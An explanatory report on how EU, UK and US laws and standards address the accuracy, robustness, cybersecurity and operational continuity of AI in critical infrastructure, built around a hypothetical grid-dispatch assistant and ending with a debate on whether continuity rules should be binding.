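The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the requirements for their accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which apply throughout a system's life.

The developer must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by what measure. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings, such as the failure of a line sensor that feeds the grid assistant. If the system keeps learning after it is sold, the developer must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

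The cybersecurity requirement addresses outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. Article 15 lists data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality, and requires measures against them "where appropriate". It does not mention prompt injection, but its phrase "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" probably covers it. An attack that only delays a correct answer is harder to fit into any of these categories.

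*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly whether or not someone is attacking it. The Act covers accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs, so developers must design for both.

Article 15 comes closest to addressing continuity of operation when it lets developers achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but it doesn't require these plans. A recital (an explanatory passage in the Act), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a fail-safe plan as a way for the system to interrupt its own operation safely. A grid assistant that switched itself off after a strange reading would fit that description, but the dispatcher would then have to handle an overloaded line without it.

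The Act also requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness and doesn't set a number. Technical standards should make this more precise, and a developer that follows a "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. However, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Until the others appear, a developer has to defend its own choice of tests, perhaps using measures like those Tjhay and colleagues proposed.

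The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It confirms that an AI product satisfies the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The product must still meet Article 15's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

### When infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

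Much of the AI in critical infrastructure will probably not count as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft EU guidelines, gives three conditions, all of which a system has to meet:

- Its intended use is as a "safety component".
- It helps manage or operate critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
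- A government has designated its operator as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive.

The same pump controller could therefore be high-risk at a designated utility but not at an undesignated one. Hospitals and banks are not on this list, though some of their AI is high-risk for other reasons, such as being part of a medical device.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples of which AI systems are high-risk. An AI pressure sensor in a water network is high-risk, but a model that forecasts electricity demand is not, because other equipment handles the grid's safety. AI used only for cybersecurity monitoring is also not high-risk.

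The grid assistant's status is unclear because it resembles both a high-risk example and one that is not high-risk. The high-risk example is AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or grid stability. The other is a system that warns the control room of a likely outage so that an operator can switch loads, which is not high-risk because it only adds to the operator's options. The assistant is probably not high-risk while it only advises, but is much more likely to be high-risk once it can switch lines itself.

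The July amendment narrowed the category of safety components by excluding AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience, with no bearing on safety. Any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. An assistant sold as an aid to efficiency may therefore count as one if dispatchers always accept its advice, since its failure could cause a blackout.

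According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the guidelines aren't law, but regulators will use them as a starting point, and the European Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### The new dates

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the standards and many national authorities were not ready.

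| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI in listed uses, including critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Rules for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems at private companies are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole product line, so a developer that sells its first grid assistant in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 15. Developers and regulators may well disagree about whether retraining a model changes its design.

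### Europe's continuity laws

Continuity duties apply whether or not an AI system is high-risk. The EU's NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, transport, health and cloud computing. Article 21 requires them to manage risks to their computer systems with measures including backups, disaster recovery, crisis management and supply-chain security. They must also give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours.

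The CER Directive covers threats that NIS2 does not, such as floods, sabotage and staff shortages. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. Each entity must then assess its risks and take measures to resist disruption and restore its essential service. Most of these duties begin ten months after the entity learns of its designation. Countries implement both directives through their own laws, so details differ.

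Finance has more specific rules. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and treats a bank's AI like any other information technology. Banks have to test their continuity plans and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. European supervisors can oversee the most important technology suppliers directly. Banks therefore have to plan for the loss of a model before the AI Act's 2027 date.

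### Britain

British financial firms have similar duties. Since 2025 they have had to stay within their impact tolerances during severe but plausible disruptions. The Treasury can also designate suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system as "critical third parties". Shelby reports that commentators expect these to include major AI and cloud companies.

In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on the most advanced AI models. They called on boards to understand the risks, and on firms to fix flaws faster, manage their suppliers and recover quickly. Shelby cites the statement as one way British authorities are connecting AI to their resilience rules. That seems to overstate the connection, because the statement is almost entirely about attackers who use AI, not about a bank whose own model stops working. According to a footnote, the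 statement is not meant to create new expectations.

Outside finance, the UK's main cyber rules for essential services date from 2018. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would update them and cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. The bill reached its committee stage in the House of Lords on 1 September 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). The site expected it to become law late in the year but have little practical effect until about 2028. In June, MPs voted 255 to 77 against a clause that would have required a government strategy on reliance on foreign technology (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Such a strategy could have covered utilities that rent AI models from abroad.

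### The United States

CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology and its CI Fortify programme are voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to influence regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits after an incident (client note, *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is also voluntary. The preliminary draft from December 2025 applies the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. An operator can use it to add AI to an existing security programme, but it does not set a minimum level of service.

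The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes binding rules for the high-voltage grid. A federal regulator approves them and can impose fines of more than $1 million a day. The security standards cover computers whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. The grid assistant might be covered, since an overloaded line in the earlier example disconnects after ten minutes, but a utility could argue that it isn't because a dispatcher decides whether to act on its advice.

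Another of these standards, EOP-008, covers continuity of operations. If a grid operator loses its main control centre, its backup functions must be fully working within two hours. The standard does not mention AI, but it would apply if an attack on an AI system disabled the control centre.

These standards mostly leave out local distribution networks, and the federal rules for water are much weaker. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and write an emergency plan every five years. Braham, the Minnesota town whose treatment plant shut down in the July 2026 attack, is too small for the law to apply.

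### What the ETSI and ISO standards add

Formal standards give more detail than the laws, though following them is usually voluntary. EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles for securing AI, from design to the end of a system's life. It includes prompt injection as a risk and covers recovery as well as prevention. Under the standard, operators should adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI and be able to restore a known good state.

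ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, describes how an organisation should manage its AI, and auditors can certify organisations that follow it. The certificate is evidence of good procedures, but it does not show that a particular model can withstand an attack. ISO 22301 is a similar standard for business continuity and applies to any kind of disruption. A utility could hold both certificates without ever having tested what happens when its AI fails, if the teams responsible for AI and business continuity never planned together.

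### Who is responsible for the grid assistant?

A grid company in the EU, designated as a critical entity, might rent the assistant from an American developer that runs it on another company's cloud.

| | Rules for the AI system | Continuity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Article 15, if the assistant is high-risk | Usually only what its contract with the grid company requires |
| Grid company | If the assistant is high-risk, follow the instructions, have trained people oversee it and keep its logs | NIS2 and CER |
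| Cloud provider | If the assistant is high-risk, a written agreement to give the developer the information and help it needs to comply | NIS2, for its own cloud service |

The AI Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, including American developers, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A company may also have to report the same failure more than once. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that one event can trigger reporting duties under several EU laws, although the AI Act tries to limit the overlap.

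These rules do not cover some of the most likely problems. Suppose the developer updates the model and its advice gets slightly worse. If the assistant is not high-risk, Article 15 does not apply. The power stays on, so there is probably no incident to report under NIS2. The grid company remains responsible for the city's supply but may not notice the change.

The developer could also withdraw the model. None of these laws requires it to keep supplying the model, and the written agreements in the AI Act cover compliance, not continued service. DORA would require a bank to have an exit plan, but the grid company has only the more general duties in NIS2 and CER. These laws also do not specify how many dispatchers must be able to work without the assistant. The grid company can fill some of these gaps by contract, for example by requiring 90 days' notice of any update and six months' notice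 of withdrawal.

### Should continuity rules be binding?

The main argument for binding rules is that a utility does not pay the full cost of a blackout. Suppose training and extra dispatchers cost £400,000 a year and prevent one long blackout every ten years. The blackout would cost the utility £1 million and its customers £20 million. On average, the utility saves £100,000 a year by spending £400,000, so it has a financial reason not to spend the money, even though the utility and its customers together would save £2.1 million a year. Voluntary advice does not change that calculation. A single company also cannot deal with the risk that all its neighbours rely on the same AI supplier.

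Some in industry also support more government action. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, recommends making operational resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition's members include companies that sell security products and could profit from such a policy.

Opponents can point to the European Union's 2026 amendment to the AI Act, which acknowledged that late standards and missing authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has declined to write AI-specific rules because the technology changes too quickly. Delay can also harm the people the rules are meant to protect. If an AI assistant would prevent two hours of blackouts a year in a city, an 18-month approval process would mean three more hours of blackouts.

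Companies can also meet some rules with paperwork alone. If the law requires a continuity plan, a utility can write and file one without ever finding out that it has too few staff to carry it out. Companies also have a reason to describe their AI as purely advisory, so that it stays out of the high-risk category.

These objections are strongest against rules that prescribe documents or particular technology, and weaker against rules like the two-hour limit for grid control centres, which sets a result and leaves the method to the operator. A similar rule for AI could require a utility to show that it can still supply its most important customers during an annual exercise without its AI. The utility could adopt a new model without waiting for approval, as long as it could still pass the exercise. Small utilities would find this expensive, so governments would probably have to help pay for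 it or let neighbouring utilities share trained crews.
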